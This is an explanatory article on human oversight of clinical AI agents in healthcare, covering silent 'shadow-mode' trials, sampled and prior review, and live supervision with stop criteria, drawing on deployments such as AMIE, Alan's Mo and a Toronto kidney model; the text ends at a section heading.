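# Human oversight of deployed clinical AI agents: shadow-mode deployment and sampled review

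## What clinical AI agents do and how people can oversee them

A clinical AI agent is software, built on a large language model, that carries out a care task itself. (A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to reply in writing or speech.) The agent may phone a patient before a procedure, take a medical history, answer a health question or renew a prescription. Software that only advises a clinician, for example by flagging a suspicious X-ray, is not a clinical AI agent, because the clinician still decides what happens next.

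Human oversight means that people watch what the agent does and step in when it puts a patient at risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to assign somebody this role and train them for it. This monitor may be a nurse, a physician, a pharmacist or a trained administrator. They need enough understanding to recognise trouble and enough control to act on it. If a monitor has the responsibility but not the control, the organisation only appears to have oversight.

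### Four jobs

Some clinical AI agents make outreach calls to patients. UC San Diego Health's *First of its kind AI voice tool redefines GI procedure prep* describes the health system's agent, which phones patients before a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy and uses data from their records to take them through preparation, medication and logistics. WSOC-TV's *How AI is improving care, reducing burnout in Charlotte’s healthcare systems* reports that Atrium Health in Charlotte used an agent called Anna to follow up with 15,000 patients with high blood pressure over a couple of weeks, and that more than 600 of them, about 4 percent, went on to receive nursing care. The agent was probably the only contact for most of the others.

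Agents now also answer phone calls. Duke Cancer Institute is extending a voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites, after a pilot cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds (Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). Amazon's agents handle routine incoming calls to clinics on their own, including prescription requests (Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*).

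In pre-visit history taking, the agent interviews the patient some days before an appointment and gives the clinician a summary. Google's AMIE did this by text chat with 100 patients of a Boston clinic in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). Medical chat is more open-ended because the patient chooses the question. Mo, the agent in *Conversational Medical AI* (2024), answers members of the health insurer Alan in a chat service staffed by the insurer's own doctors. Finally, an agent handles prescription renewals in a Utah pilot.

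The risk of using a clinical AI agent depends on its task. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025) ranks scheduling and billing as low risk, preventive outreach and reminders as moderate, and medical advice and triage as high. But a call can become riskier as it goes on. A colonoscopy reminder, for example, goes from moderate to high risk if the patient asks whether to stop taking a blood thinner. Anyone planning oversight must therefore consider what patients may bring up as well as what the agent's script contains.

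### Why an agent needs different oversight from an advisory tool

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. He was receiving an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's software flagged sepsis. Protocol called for intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse told Hart to start them. Hart refused because he had seen a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and judged that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

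The alert pointed the staff towards the wrong treatment. Three trained people stood between it and the patient, but stopping the error still took a nurse willing to disobey. By contrast, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) note in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that no member of the clinical team is present in each conversation between a phone agent and a patient, so checking every reply before the patient hears it may not be feasible. The patient can act on a wrong instruction at once, and the staff may learn of it only from a transcript or the patient's next visit.

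Patients can't be relied on to catch the mistake either. Adams and colleagues warn that people may take what a natural-sounding voice tells them as definitive, which could be catastrophic if the agent recommends self-care to someone with a life-threatening condition. Some patients never get usable advice. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a fictional shift assembled from real nurses' experiences, in which an older man throws a shoe at the screen of a discharge "AI nurse" that can't understand his accented speech. A nurse on the ward would notice that, but if the same man hung up on a phone agent, staff might not notice.

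People oversee clinical agents partly through escalation, in which the agent hands a case to a human when a rule or its own uncertainty calls for it. Escalation covers only the problems that the agent or its rules detect. An agent that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion has no reason to call a nurse, so someone also has to check conversations that the agent did not flag, which takes work. Mount Sinai's agent Sofiya, which phones patients before heart procedures, saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, according to the director of the unit that uses it, but a nurse at the hospital testified that nurses must still check its work. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*, an interview study, one nurse worried that if staff forget to check afterwards, the patient will keep the wrong information and nobody will correct it in time.

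### Four configurations

Poursoltan and colleagues classify deployments by what happens to the software's output and what role the human has. Their scheme also covers models that only predict risk. The table applies the scheme to agents, and its last column lists implications of the definitions.

| Configuration | What the monitor sees | When | What staff can still undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
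| Silent | Logged output, for comparison with real outcomes or a reference answer | Apart from care; decision-makers never see it | Nothing needs undoing |
| Human in the loop | Each draft or proposed action | Before it takes effect | Everything, by editing or rejecting it |
| Human on the loop | Escalated cases and a selection of the others | Shortly after the agent has acted | The consequences, if the review comes soon enough |
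| Automated | Escalated cases, outcome figures, safety signals | On escalation, and in continuing monitoring | Little that has already happened; staff can narrow, pause or withdraw the agent |

Human in the loop seems to be the safest arrangement that still does useful work, but its approval records are hard to interpret. A clinician who approves draft after draft without edits may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading. Clinicians also make mistakes. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI models extracted hospital quality measures from records, and in nearly half of the disagreements with human abstractors, the human was wrong and the AI was right. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend adjudicating disagreements before counting them as AI errors.

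With a human on the loop, the usefulness of a review depends on how soon it happens. Suppose the agent gives a patient the wrong fasting instructions on a Tuesday for a procedure on Friday. A nurse who reads the transcript on Wednesday can phone the patient and correct the instructions, but by the following Monday the nurse can only record the error.

The automated configuration resembles on-the-loop oversight, because in both the agent acts first and hands some cases over to people. On the loop, staff are still finding out whether the agent escalates the right cases, whereas an automated service should start with escalation criteria already in place, perhaps from an earlier period on the loop. Staff of the automated service then track outcomes and how much human work remains.

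Poursoltan and colleagues caution that their four configurations are not necessarily sequential and that greater automation is not inherently the preferred endpoint. For many uses, they think, a human in the loop may remain the right arrangement permanently. The American Medical Association's nonbinding October 2026 framework for agents is compatible with this view. It makes an agent's authority depend on evidence and continued performance, so authority can shrink as well as grow (Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). Other schemes encourage readers to see autonomy as a sequence of steps. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), for example, numbers its levels from assisted through cooperative to fully autonomous.

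Labels for human oversight need to be checked against practice. Jie Cao, who led the data science for UC San Diego's colonoscopy calls, described the service as a "human-in-the-loop model", but it looks like a human on the loop under the definitions in a paper Cao co-authored with Poursoltan and colleagues. The agent speaks to patients directly, and clinical teams review the outcomes of the calls and follow up where necessary.

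### Two meanings of "shadow mode"

Live supervision, in which the agent deals with real patients while a monitor watches and can interrupt or take over, fits none of the four exactly. The monitor is not in the loop in the sense above, because the agent's words reach the patient unreviewed. The monitor is not on the loop either, because Poursoltan and colleagues define on-the-loop oversight as asynchronous, and the monitor watches in real time. Live supervision usually comes with stop criteria, which are written in advance and specify when the monitor must interrupt the agent. A typical criterion is a patient's request to end the session.

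"Shadow mode" can mean either silent deployment or live supervision, depending on who shadows whom. In silent deployment, the agent shadows the staff. It runs on real cases, but the system only logs its output, and neither patients nor staff act on it. In live supervision, a clinician shadows the agent, as a senior doctor might shadow a trainee.

Published definitions of "shadow mode" tend to describe silent deployment. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* uses the term for software whose output stays out of the medical record and clinical decisions. The NHS evaluation in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* used it the same way and hid the results from radiologists. The vendor Novoflow uses the term more loosely. Its page *Is there a "listen-only" training mode for AI voice agents?* (2026)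 applies it to an agent that listens to staff calls and generates answers for later comparison. Another Novoflow page applies it to software that shows staff suggested answers on screen during the call, which is neither silent deployment nor live supervision.

The term "silent" can also mislead. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a trial in Singapore as a silent deployment, although nurses and junior doctors read the chatbot's answers after finalising their own decisions. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) found that terms for silent trials vary widely and that no formal guidance exists, according to the scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

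A buyer may hear that an agent completed 2,000 calls in shadow mode and harmed no patient. If the agent ran silently, it could not have harmed anyone because no patient heard it, so the buyer should ask how often its logged answers were wrong. If it spoke to patients under live supervision, the record is impressive only to the extent that the monitors seldom had to step in. That record also describes an agent with a clinician watching, and the buyer may be about to install one without that supervision.

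A regulator who confuses the two arrangements can make a more serious mistake, because they require different permissions. Local governance teams could approve the chest X-ray study as a service evaluation because it didn't change existing workflows. The AMIE study, in which an agent talked with patients, needed an ethics board's approval and each patient's written consent. That study used both arrangements. Physicians supervised the chats live, while the agent's management plans went into a log that neither patients nor their clinicians saw. Calling the whole study "shadow mode" would hide the fact that patients interacted with the agent.

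Some public programmes also use the term "shadow mode" ambiguously. The US research agency ARPA-H is funding work towards an agent for heart failure patients that the Food and Drug Administration would authorise. ARPA-H has announced "shadow-mode deployments" at Kaiser Permanente without defining them, so readers cannot tell whether patients will talk to the agent in that phase.

### Prior approval, retrospective review and sampled review

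Under prior approval, a licensed person must accept each of the agent's proposals before it takes effect. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes agents that draft orders, messages and referrals, then wait for a clinician's signature. The method suits prescriptions because there is a natural pause between proposal and effect, which is missing in a conversation, where each sentence takes effect as the patient hears it.

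*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE that splits the work between the agent and a physician. The agent takes the history freely but withholds any diagnosis or recommendation, and a second program checks each reply for such advice. The agent then writes a case note and a draft message to the patient. A physician reads and edits both, then either authorises the message or arranges to follow up with the patient directly. The team tested this on 60 simulated cases with actors as patients, so the study demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how busy clinics would use it.

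Retrospective review happens after an interaction has taken effect. A physician rates each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, for example, but the patient may have read the reply by then. Sampled review is retrospective review of only some interactions, which the organisation chooses at random, by risk, or both. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review article, sensibly proposes that an audit afterwards may be enough for administrative tasks, while decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger control beforehand. It adds that a human in the loop is no safeguard if they have too little time or too many outputs to examine.

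Monitors can also miss errors in the interactions they review. Reviewer sensitivity is the share of real errors in those interactions that a monitor notices. If a batch of transcripts contains 20 real errors and the monitor marks 14, reviewer sensitivity is 70 percent, and the other six errors pass as approved. The calculations in later sections use an invented service whose agent makes 10,000 patient calls a month at eight minutes each.

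### Who can judge what

Different staff can review different parts of an agent's call to a patient before a colonoscopy. A trained administrator can tell whether the agent confirmed the patient's identity before discussing anything private, reached the end of its checklist, was courteous, and let the patient speak. A nurse can judge the clinical content, such as whether the preparation instructions were right and whether the patient's passing remark about dizziness deserved a follow-up call. Whether the patient should stop a blood thinner is a treatment decision for a physician or another professional licensed to make it.

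Vedadi and colleagues give a usable test for that last category. They count advice as individualised, and so needing a licensed professional, when it offers a diagnosis fitted to the patient or recommends a treatment, medicine, test, referral or lifestyle change for that patient's needs. A job title is only a rough guide to who can give such advice. For example, nurse practitioners in the clinic where AMIE ran treat patients without direct oversight from attending physicians. A pharmacist is an obvious choice to monitor a renewal agent for doses and drug interactions.

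Nurses have done most of the checking in at least one large exercise. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), in which the agent company Hippocratic AI describes its own testing, reports that 6,294 registered nurses and 233 physicians were among the clinicians who assessed its agent before deployment. Specially trained nurses then decided whether each flagged concern was clinically valid and how severe it was. This shows that nurses can review at scale, but not whether they catch what physicians would. The kind of nurse matters too. At UC San Diego, the nursing executive Shannon Brown found that ambulatory nurses were better suited to talking with the patients than procedure-unit nurses, who lacked experience coordinating outpatient care.

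The administrator's share of the review is an inference from what the work requires. Administrators can save nurses time by checking whether an agent verified the patient's identity, finished every item and stayed friendly. But an agent can do all of this while giving the wrong dose, and an administrator would approve that call. The arrangement therefore works only if administrators send anything clinical to a nurse and nobody counts their approval as a clinical review.

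## Running the agent silently before anyone relies on it

An organisation can start with silent deployment, when the agent's mistakes waste only staff time. The method comes from prediction software, such as programs that read scans, and most published experience is still with that kind of software. It suits agents that read records or process renewals, but it works much less well for agents that hold conversations, and careful set-up cannot fix this.

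### The procedure

1. Connect the agent to live data. The agent should get the same records, in the same format and with the same delays, as it would in service. A replay of old records can't reveal a late or broken data feed, so the test of antibiotic advice on 493 past admissions in *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* isn't a silent deployment, despite its "shadow-mode" label. Live need not mean instant, though. Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice*, explain that they dropped their plan for a real-time feed because the staff had 96 hours to act on the agent's findings.

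2. Log every output together with the input, the time, and the exact version of the model and its instructions. Vendors sometimes change a model without notice, and evidence about the old version may not hold for the new one.

3. Hide the log from patients and from anyone who treats them. A doctor who sees the agent's answer may follow it, and then the two agree for the wrong reason. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, had a separate research team record their model's predictions. The team also needs a rule for what to do when someone reading the log spots a danger that the clinicians have missed.

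4. Obtain a reference answer for each case. Sometimes it is enough to wait. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, software at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the actual stays showed whether it was right. Otherwise clinicians have to work out the right answer themselves, which is slow.

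5. Compare the two, settle the disagreements, and sort the agent's errors by how much harm they could do.

6. Break the results down by patient group, for example by sex, age, language and clinic. A good average can hide a group that the agent serves badly.

7. Decide whether to go live, to fix the agent and repeat the run on new cases, or to stop.

Step 4 was impractical in the Greater Manchester chest X-ray evaluation. The software ran for two months on 13,802 X-rays, too short a time to learn which patients had lung cancer, so the live run couldn't reveal any cancers the software missed. The team therefore assumed that 1 percent of the X-rays showed a detectable cancer, and measured the software's sensitivity on 1,282 earlier patients with confirmed cancers. The assumed rate had little effect on the estimate of false alarms. For any assumed rate between 0.5 and 2 percent, the software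 would have correctly left about 79 to 80 percent of cancer-free patients out of the priority queue.

### What to fix in advance

Silent trials still have no formal guideline, and the review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found huge variation in how teams run them and what they measure, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials reported technical scores of no clinical use, and others reported the bare minimum, without describing how the model performed in a clinical setting. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major knowledge gap. McCradden leads a project to write the missing guidance and wants silent trials to become mandatory. She also co-authored the Tikhomirov review and the kidney trial described below,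 so the case for silent trials comes partly from people who run them.

Until there is a standard, each team has to set its own rules. Before the first case, it should write down how long the run will last, how many cases it will include, and what result counts as a pass. Otherwise, the team can stop after a good week or decide afterwards that whatever score it got was good enough.

The length of the silent run depends mostly on how long the reference answers take to arrive and how much the work varies over time. The Great Ormond Street run lasted six months, and the team reported results month by month, so a decline would have been visible.

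The number of cases follows from how precise the answer has to be. To estimate an accuracy *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95 percent confidence, a team needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

cases. The team behind PEACH, the Singapore chatbot that answers staff questions about preparing patients for surgery, expected 95 percent accuracy and accepted a margin of 5 percentage points. That gives 73 cases, and the team aimed for 80 in case some proved invalid. A margin of 1 point would have required about 1,825.

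Rare but serious errors need a different calculation. If a team checks *n* cases and finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*. After 80 clean cases, for example, it could still be nearly 4 percent. In the example service, which handles 10,000 calls a month, an error rate of one in 1,000 would affect ten patients a month. To rule that rate out, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 calls and find no serious errors, which would take 400 hours of listening at eight minutes a call.

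The pass mark should distinguish between kinds of error. An agent that is right 97 percent of the time might be acceptable if its errors are clumsy phrases, but not if they are wrong doses. Someone must also be accountable for the pass mark. In the scheme that Gallifant and colleagues use, clinical informatics staff work out the acceptable error thresholds, and the hospital's governance board is accountable for them.

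### A model that failed its silent trial

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney caused by urine not draining properly. In some infants it goes away without treatment, while others have an obstruction that needs surgery. A team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto built a model that uses ultrasound images to tell the two groups apart, hoping to spare infants invasive tests.

The team measured the model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, which the team had kept out of training.

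The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Clinicians treated patients as usual while the research team fed the new ultrasound images to the model. On 523 kidney scans from 150 patients, the AUC was 0.50. At the team's chosen threshold, the model classed every kidney as obstructed. It raised a false alarm for every unobstructed kidney, but an evaluation that counted only missed obstructions would have shown no errors.

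Kwong and colleagues considered three possible causes of the model's poor performance: the new patients were younger, the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. No test on the original data could have exposed this problem, because all the original images were JPEGs.

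The team then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans from 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91. The model caught 97 percent of obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 54 percent of the others.

The breakdown by patient group needs more caution. The model's sensitivity was at least 95 percent in every group that had any obstructed kidneys, but the 100 percent figure for girls comes from only six obstructed scans, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 54 percent. Kwong and colleagues also write that specificity (the share of unobstructed kidneys that the model correctly clears) exceeded 50 percent in all groups, but their table gives 48 percent for swelling on the left side. The reference answer is also imperfect, because the team counted a kidney as obstructed if a surgeon eventually operated, and that depends partly on the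 surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

Something similar could happen to an agent that reads clinical notes if the hospital introduces a new note template or switches to automatic transcription. Gallifant and colleagues propose testing for this quarterly by putting notes with known answers into new formats and checking that the agent's score stays within 3 percentage points.

### Silent runs with language models

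In the PEACH study, five nurses and five junior doctors put 80 questions to the chatbot after making their own decisions. Because a language model can answer the same question differently on different days, the researchers later submitted each question twice more. Anaesthesiologists marked the answers against the hospital's own protocols first, then against international guidelines and published evidence. If none of these settled the matter, a group of experts discussed it. More than one answer is often acceptable, so the experts could accept several, as long as each was safe and reasonable.

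PEACH answered 78 of the 80 questions correctly the first time, and 75 of the 80 correctly all three times. Repeating a question reveals unstable answers but not consistently wrong ones. The chatbot got one question wrong on every attempt, advising staff to stop the diabetes drug empagliflozin one day before surgery instead of three. The hospital's protocol gave the three-day rule for the whole drug family but named only a related drug, dapagliflozin, as an example. After the team added empagliflozin to the protocol text, the chatbot answered correctly all three times.

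The team reports that the correction raised accuracy to 97.9 percent, significantly above its 95 percent benchmark. But the significance test treats 240 answers as separate cases, although there were only 80 questions, and the improvement came from repeating the question that had exposed the fault. The Toronto team's second trial is the better model because it used new patients. The PEACH clinic sees about 120 patients a day, and users chose which questions to submit, so nobody knows how the chatbot would have done on questions they didn't submit.

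Even the senior doctors disagreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61 and 0.78 in comparisons between attending anaesthesiologists (1 is complete agreement). An agent that disagrees with one attending may therefore agree with another, and a team that uses a single doctor's decision as the reference answer will count some of these differences as errors.

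The irAE-agent at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, took longer to prepare. Immune checkpoint inhibitors are drugs that help the immune system fight cancer but can also make it attack healthy organs. Doctors often record signs of these immune-related adverse events (irAEs) only in free text. Each morning the agent searches the notes of patients on these drugs, proposes a severity grade and links it to the supporting evidence. The team spent about six months labeling past notes, with two annotators for each note and an oncologist to settle disagreements. Research coordinators then tried the agent on past records. After that, it ran silently for three months while the team logged and checked its alerts without sharing them with the wider clinical staff.

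Gallifant and colleagues set four pass marks beforehand and report the results of a 12-week prospective study, which appears to be the silent period.

| Measure | Pass mark | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Macro F1 | At least 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Precision | At least 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Median time to alert | Under 2 days | 24 hours |
| Override rate | Under 10 percent | 2 percent |

Precision is the share of the agent's alerts that are correct, and sensitivity is the share of real events that the agent finds. F1 combines the two, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores over the categories. The override rate is how often a human annotator disagreed with the agent's label.

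The agent passed comfortably, but the table has no separate line for missed events. In the earlier test on past notes, its sensitivity was 0.84, so it missed about one event in six. That may be tolerable for its first job, suggesting patients for a research biobank with a person checking each one. The hospital is also considering using it to direct patients to a specialist service, where a missed event would matter more. Running the agent cost about $2 per 100 notes, so the labels were probably the expensive part.

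### Why a silent agent can't hold a conversation

The irAE-agent reads notes that would have been written without it, but a phone agent helps create the conversation it responds to, because what the patient says depends on what the agent has just said.

When an agent runs silently, reviewers can judge each reply it proposes, but only as a reply to a conversation that a clinician has led so far. For example, a nurse phones a patient before a colonoscopy and asks about heart problems, and the patient mentions a blood thinner. The log shows that the agent would have asked about bowel preparation instead. The patient never heard that question, so nobody knows how they would have answered it, or whether the agent would have found out about the blood thinner later.

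This tends to make the agent look better than it is. The nurse's good questions bring out facts that the agent might never have uncovered, and the agent then has to respond to them. An agent can also score well on single replies and still make mistakes in many calls. If it makes 20 replies in an eight-minute call and each has a 98 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. In the example service, about 3,300 calls a month would contain at least one bad reply. In a live call, the patient might correct the mistake, or might be misled by it and give answers that lead to another, and a silent run can't show which would happen.

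The health insurer Alan faced this problem before it launched its medical chat agent, Mo. *Conversational Medical AI* describes three tests Alan used. The first used more than 800 questions from the French national exam for medical graduates. These helped the team choose among language models, but exam questions state the relevant facts, which an agent often has to ask a patient for.

For the second test, the team took anonymised chats between members and doctors and cut each one off just before a reply from the doctor. Mo wrote the next message, and a physician judged its content, tone and behaviour. The patients and their wording were real but, like a silent run, the method couldn't show whether Mo would have gathered the necessary information by itself. The method also requires an archive of suitable conversations. Alan had run its chat service since 2020, but *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*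 (2026) points out that privacy rules often make it hard for researchers to get real patient conversations.

In the third test, Mo conducted whole conversations with a second language model playing the patient. A "patient card" gave this simulated patient a medical history, an underlying condition, personal circumstances and a way of communicating. The team could include as many emergencies and rare conditions as it wanted without waiting for them to occur among real members. The conversation now branched according to what Mo said, but no real patient took part.

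How much that matters depends on how the simulated patients behave. Known faults include invented facts, inconsistent characters and wrong clinical details. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), two physicians read ten complete simulated dialogues and found the patients' vagueness plausible, but noticed that some patients abruptly revealed a symptom late in the dialogue or suggested their own diagnosis. Realism is also hard to judge. When three physicians in the same study compared replies from two patient simulators, their overall agreement on which was more realistic was 0.06, where 0 is about the level expected by chance.

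Simulated patients who explain themselves too well will make an agent look better than it is. *VeriSim* (2026) measured how accurate several medical language models were when simulated patients communicated less clearly. Meditron-70B's accuracy fell from 78.4 to 62.8 percent, and that of the smaller BioMistral-7B fell from 64.2 to 41.8 percent. These models are old and far weaker than those a hospital would choose today, so the size of the drop may differ for newer models. Still, anyone testing an agent with simulated patients should include some who ramble, forget and contradict themselves. Tests of a phone service would also need to include bad lines, strong accents and interruptions, which a text simulation leaves out.

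Some parts of a conversational agent can run silently without any of these difficulties. The AMIE study in Boston did this with the agent's management plans. A phone agent could listen to a nurse's whole call and log whether it would have escalated the case only after the call ends, so its decision can't change what the patient says. This would test whether the agent recognises danger in what a patient tells a nurse, but not whether it could get the same information from the patient itself. To test that, Alan eventually had to let Mo talk to real patients, with physicians reviewing its messages.

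### What silent running cannot show

A silent run can't show how people will react to the agent, because they don't hear from it. Patients may trust a phone agent too much, lie to it or hang up, and nurses may stop asking their own questions once they know that it has called. The Toronto team gathered some evidence on reactions by surveying families during its trial. Of 44 respondents, 68 percent supported using AI in their care, but this doesn't show whether they would act on its advice.

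Silent running can forecast some of the workload. The Manchester team calculated how many X-rays would join the priority queue under different settings. Prioritising 18 types of finding would have put 10.8 percent of the X-rays in the queue and caught 90.8 percent of the cancers in the comparison group. With 41 types, the figures were 37.9 and 97.3 percent. The clinicians chose 32 types, which put 21.6 percent in the queue and caught 95.9 percent of the cancers. They then knew how long the queue would be, but not how radiologists would cope with it or how much longer other patients would wait. The workload a phone agent creates is harder to predict because many of the extra tasks, such as calls from confused patients, begin only after it has spoken to someone.

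A silent run also cannot measure an agent's effect on patient outcomes. *AI as an intervention* recommends that silent trials measure something close to the outcome of interest, such as a correct prediction, and leaves the effect on patients to prospective studies, ideally randomised trials. For example, an agent may give the right fasting instructions in every logged reply, but a silent run cannot show whether more patients would arrive with an empty stomach, because that depends on what they do after the call and the agent has not called them.

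## Watching live conversations and stepping in

Live supervision makes an agent's first conversations with real patients safer. Two teams have described their supervision in detail. In the AMIE study in Boston, physicians watched 100 chats in 2025. At the health insurer Alan, doctors supervised the launch of the chat agent Mo in 2024. Both agents wrote text, which gives a monitor more time than a phone call does.

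### Before the conversation starts

Each deployment needs a way to decide which patients the agent may talk to. At the Boston clinic, triage staff had already ruled out emergencies. Brodeur and colleagues also excluded patients with a known pregnancy because of the hospital's ethics rules, and patients with a mental health complaint because nobody had tested AMIE on psychiatric problems. Alan had Mo do the screening. Over three weeks, Mo classified 640 of 1,566 conversations (41 percent) as outside its scope, because they concerned insurance or paperwork or because the patient showed signs of mental distress.

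Screening before the chat misses some patients who should be excluded. In the Boston study, two patients began the chat and then wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their booking. One had a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health concern, and both had to leave the study. A monitor therefore needs to know the excluded topics as well as the danger signs.

The monitor also needs enough information to judge when to step in. In Boston, the patient opened the chat on a computer and shared the screen with a physician over a secure video call, so the physician could read each message when the patient did. This is simple to set up, but it shows the physician only what the patient can see. Out of the patient's view, AMIE kept a running summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of the information it still lacked. That last list would help a monitor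 judge whether AMIE is still going to ask an important question. Showing the agent's confidence would help much less, because AMIE's uncertainty fell during a chat whether or not its final list of diagnoses was correct.

A monitor should also have the patient's record open. AMIE had no access to patients' records. In a call before a colonoscopy, a monitor who can't see the medication list may not notice that the agent has overlooked a blood thinner.

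Patients should know what they are talking to and who is watching. The Boston patients knew that a physician was following the chat, although the physician's camera and microphone were off. At Alan, Mo restated the patient's question, then asked whether they wanted to start with Mo or wait for a doctor. Mo's messages had a different colour from the doctors'. Of the 421 patients who responded to the offer, 340 (81 percent) chose Mo.

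### Writing the stop criteria

Supervisors with written stop criteria don't have to invent a rule while a patient waits. The Boston supervisors had four stop criteria, and their training covered a safety plan for each. The table gives invented examples of how the same criteria might apply to a phone call before a colonoscopy.

| Criterion in the AMIE study | Example in a colonoscopy call |
| --- | --- |
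| Immediate concern about harm to the patient or others | The patient mentions thoughts of suicide |
| Significant emotional distress related to the AI interaction | The patient starts crying after the agent brings up cancer |
| Potential for clinical harm, as judged by the supervisor from the conversation | The agent tells the patient to stop a blood thinner without asking why they take it |
| An explicit request from the patient to end the session | The patient says they want to hang up |

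The third criterion covers most of what can go wrong medically and gives the least guidance. Brodeur and colleagues kept the criteria flexible so that they would fit unforeseen situations. This is reasonable when the supervisors are experienced physicians, but two physicians may still disagree about when to interrupt, and a trained administrator couldn't apply the criterion at all. A service whose monitors are nurses or administrators could add narrower rules under it, such as interrupting whenever the agent tells a patient to start, stop or change a medicine.

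None of the four criteria covers a patient who raises an excluded topic, even though this happened twice. In a study, the patient can leave and see a doctor as planned, but in a routine service the monitor needs instructions for this case, including who will take over the patient's care.

Stopping a conversation too readily also hides what the agent would have done next. Suppose a patient mentions chest pain, the agent replies with a question about their diet, and a cautious nurse interrupts at once. The patient is safe, but nobody will find out whether the agent would have returned to the chest pain in its next message. If monitors often step in early, most of the evidence will be about their caution rather than the agent. The patient's safety comes first, so the sensible remedy is to have the monitor note what they feared would happen, and later replay the same opening with a simulated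 patient.

### Interrupting and taking over

The Boston supervisors could interrupt by speaking to the patient over the open video call. Alan instead built the controls into its chat software. *Conversational Medical AI* reports that a doctor could stop Mo at any point, whether it was composing a message or waiting for the patient to reply. Once stopped, Mo never came back into that conversation, so the doctor was clearly in charge and the patient didn't have to work out whose advice to follow.

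Doctors at Alan could also hide a single message. The patient could see that a message had been there, but only the doctor could still read it. A doctor who hid a message had to take over the conversation. This rule makes sense because a patient who has just read bad advice needs somebody to correct it. But it also makes hiding a message more work, so a busy doctor may leave a mediocre answer in place and correct it at the end. In an emergency, the doctor could contact the patient directly using the contact details the patient had provided.

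A phone agent needs an equivalent button that cuts off its speech mid-sentence and connects the monitor to the patient. The monitor should then give their name and role, say plainly that the agent's instruction was wrong, and give the right one. Staff should rehearse this before the first real call, because a monitor who has never pressed the button will hesitate.

Whoever interrupts the agent must be able to take over the conversation or have someone close by who can. Both teams used physicians, who could question the patient and give advice themselves. A nurse can take over a call about bowel preparation but may need a physician within minutes if the patient has chest pain. An administrator can apologise, keep the patient on the line and fetch a nurse, but if no nurse is free, interrupting the agent leaves the patient with no one to give clinical help.

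### Debriefing the patient and keeping a record

In Boston, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same video call as soon as the chat ended. The supervisor addressed any worries, cleared up confusing points and corrected any mistakes by AMIE, including hallucinations (statements that a model makes up). A supervisor could therefore let a harmless mistake pass during the chat and correct it a few minutes later. Alan had a similar step, in which the doctor reread the whole conversation and then wrote to the patient to confirm, add to or correct Mo's advice.

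These closing talks make the results harder to interpret. The Boston patients rated AMIE's conversation after the supervisor's debrief, so their ratings may partly reflect goodwill toward the physician. The doctor may also have influenced Mo's scores. Patients offered Mo gave an average satisfaction score of 4.58 out of 5, against 4.42 for patients offered only a doctor, and *Conversational Medical AI* suggests that the doctor's personal contact at the end helped to maintain trust. A service that later drops the live monitor usually drops this contact too, so its scores are likely to change.

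After each Boston chat, the supervisor filled in a short form on whether there had been a safety interruption and, if so, what type. Alan's doctors recorded more, rating every message and then separately rating Mo's questions, advice, accuracy and the conversation as a whole. The rating for questions is especially useful because it has a category for dangerous omissions. Without such a prompt, a monitor is likely to record an agent's errors but overlook questions it should have asked.

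A good record of an intervention would contain the time, the agent's exact words, the criterion that applied, what the monitor did, and what happened to the patient. It should also cover small corrections, which were the only interventions in Boston.

### One hundred supervised chats in Boston

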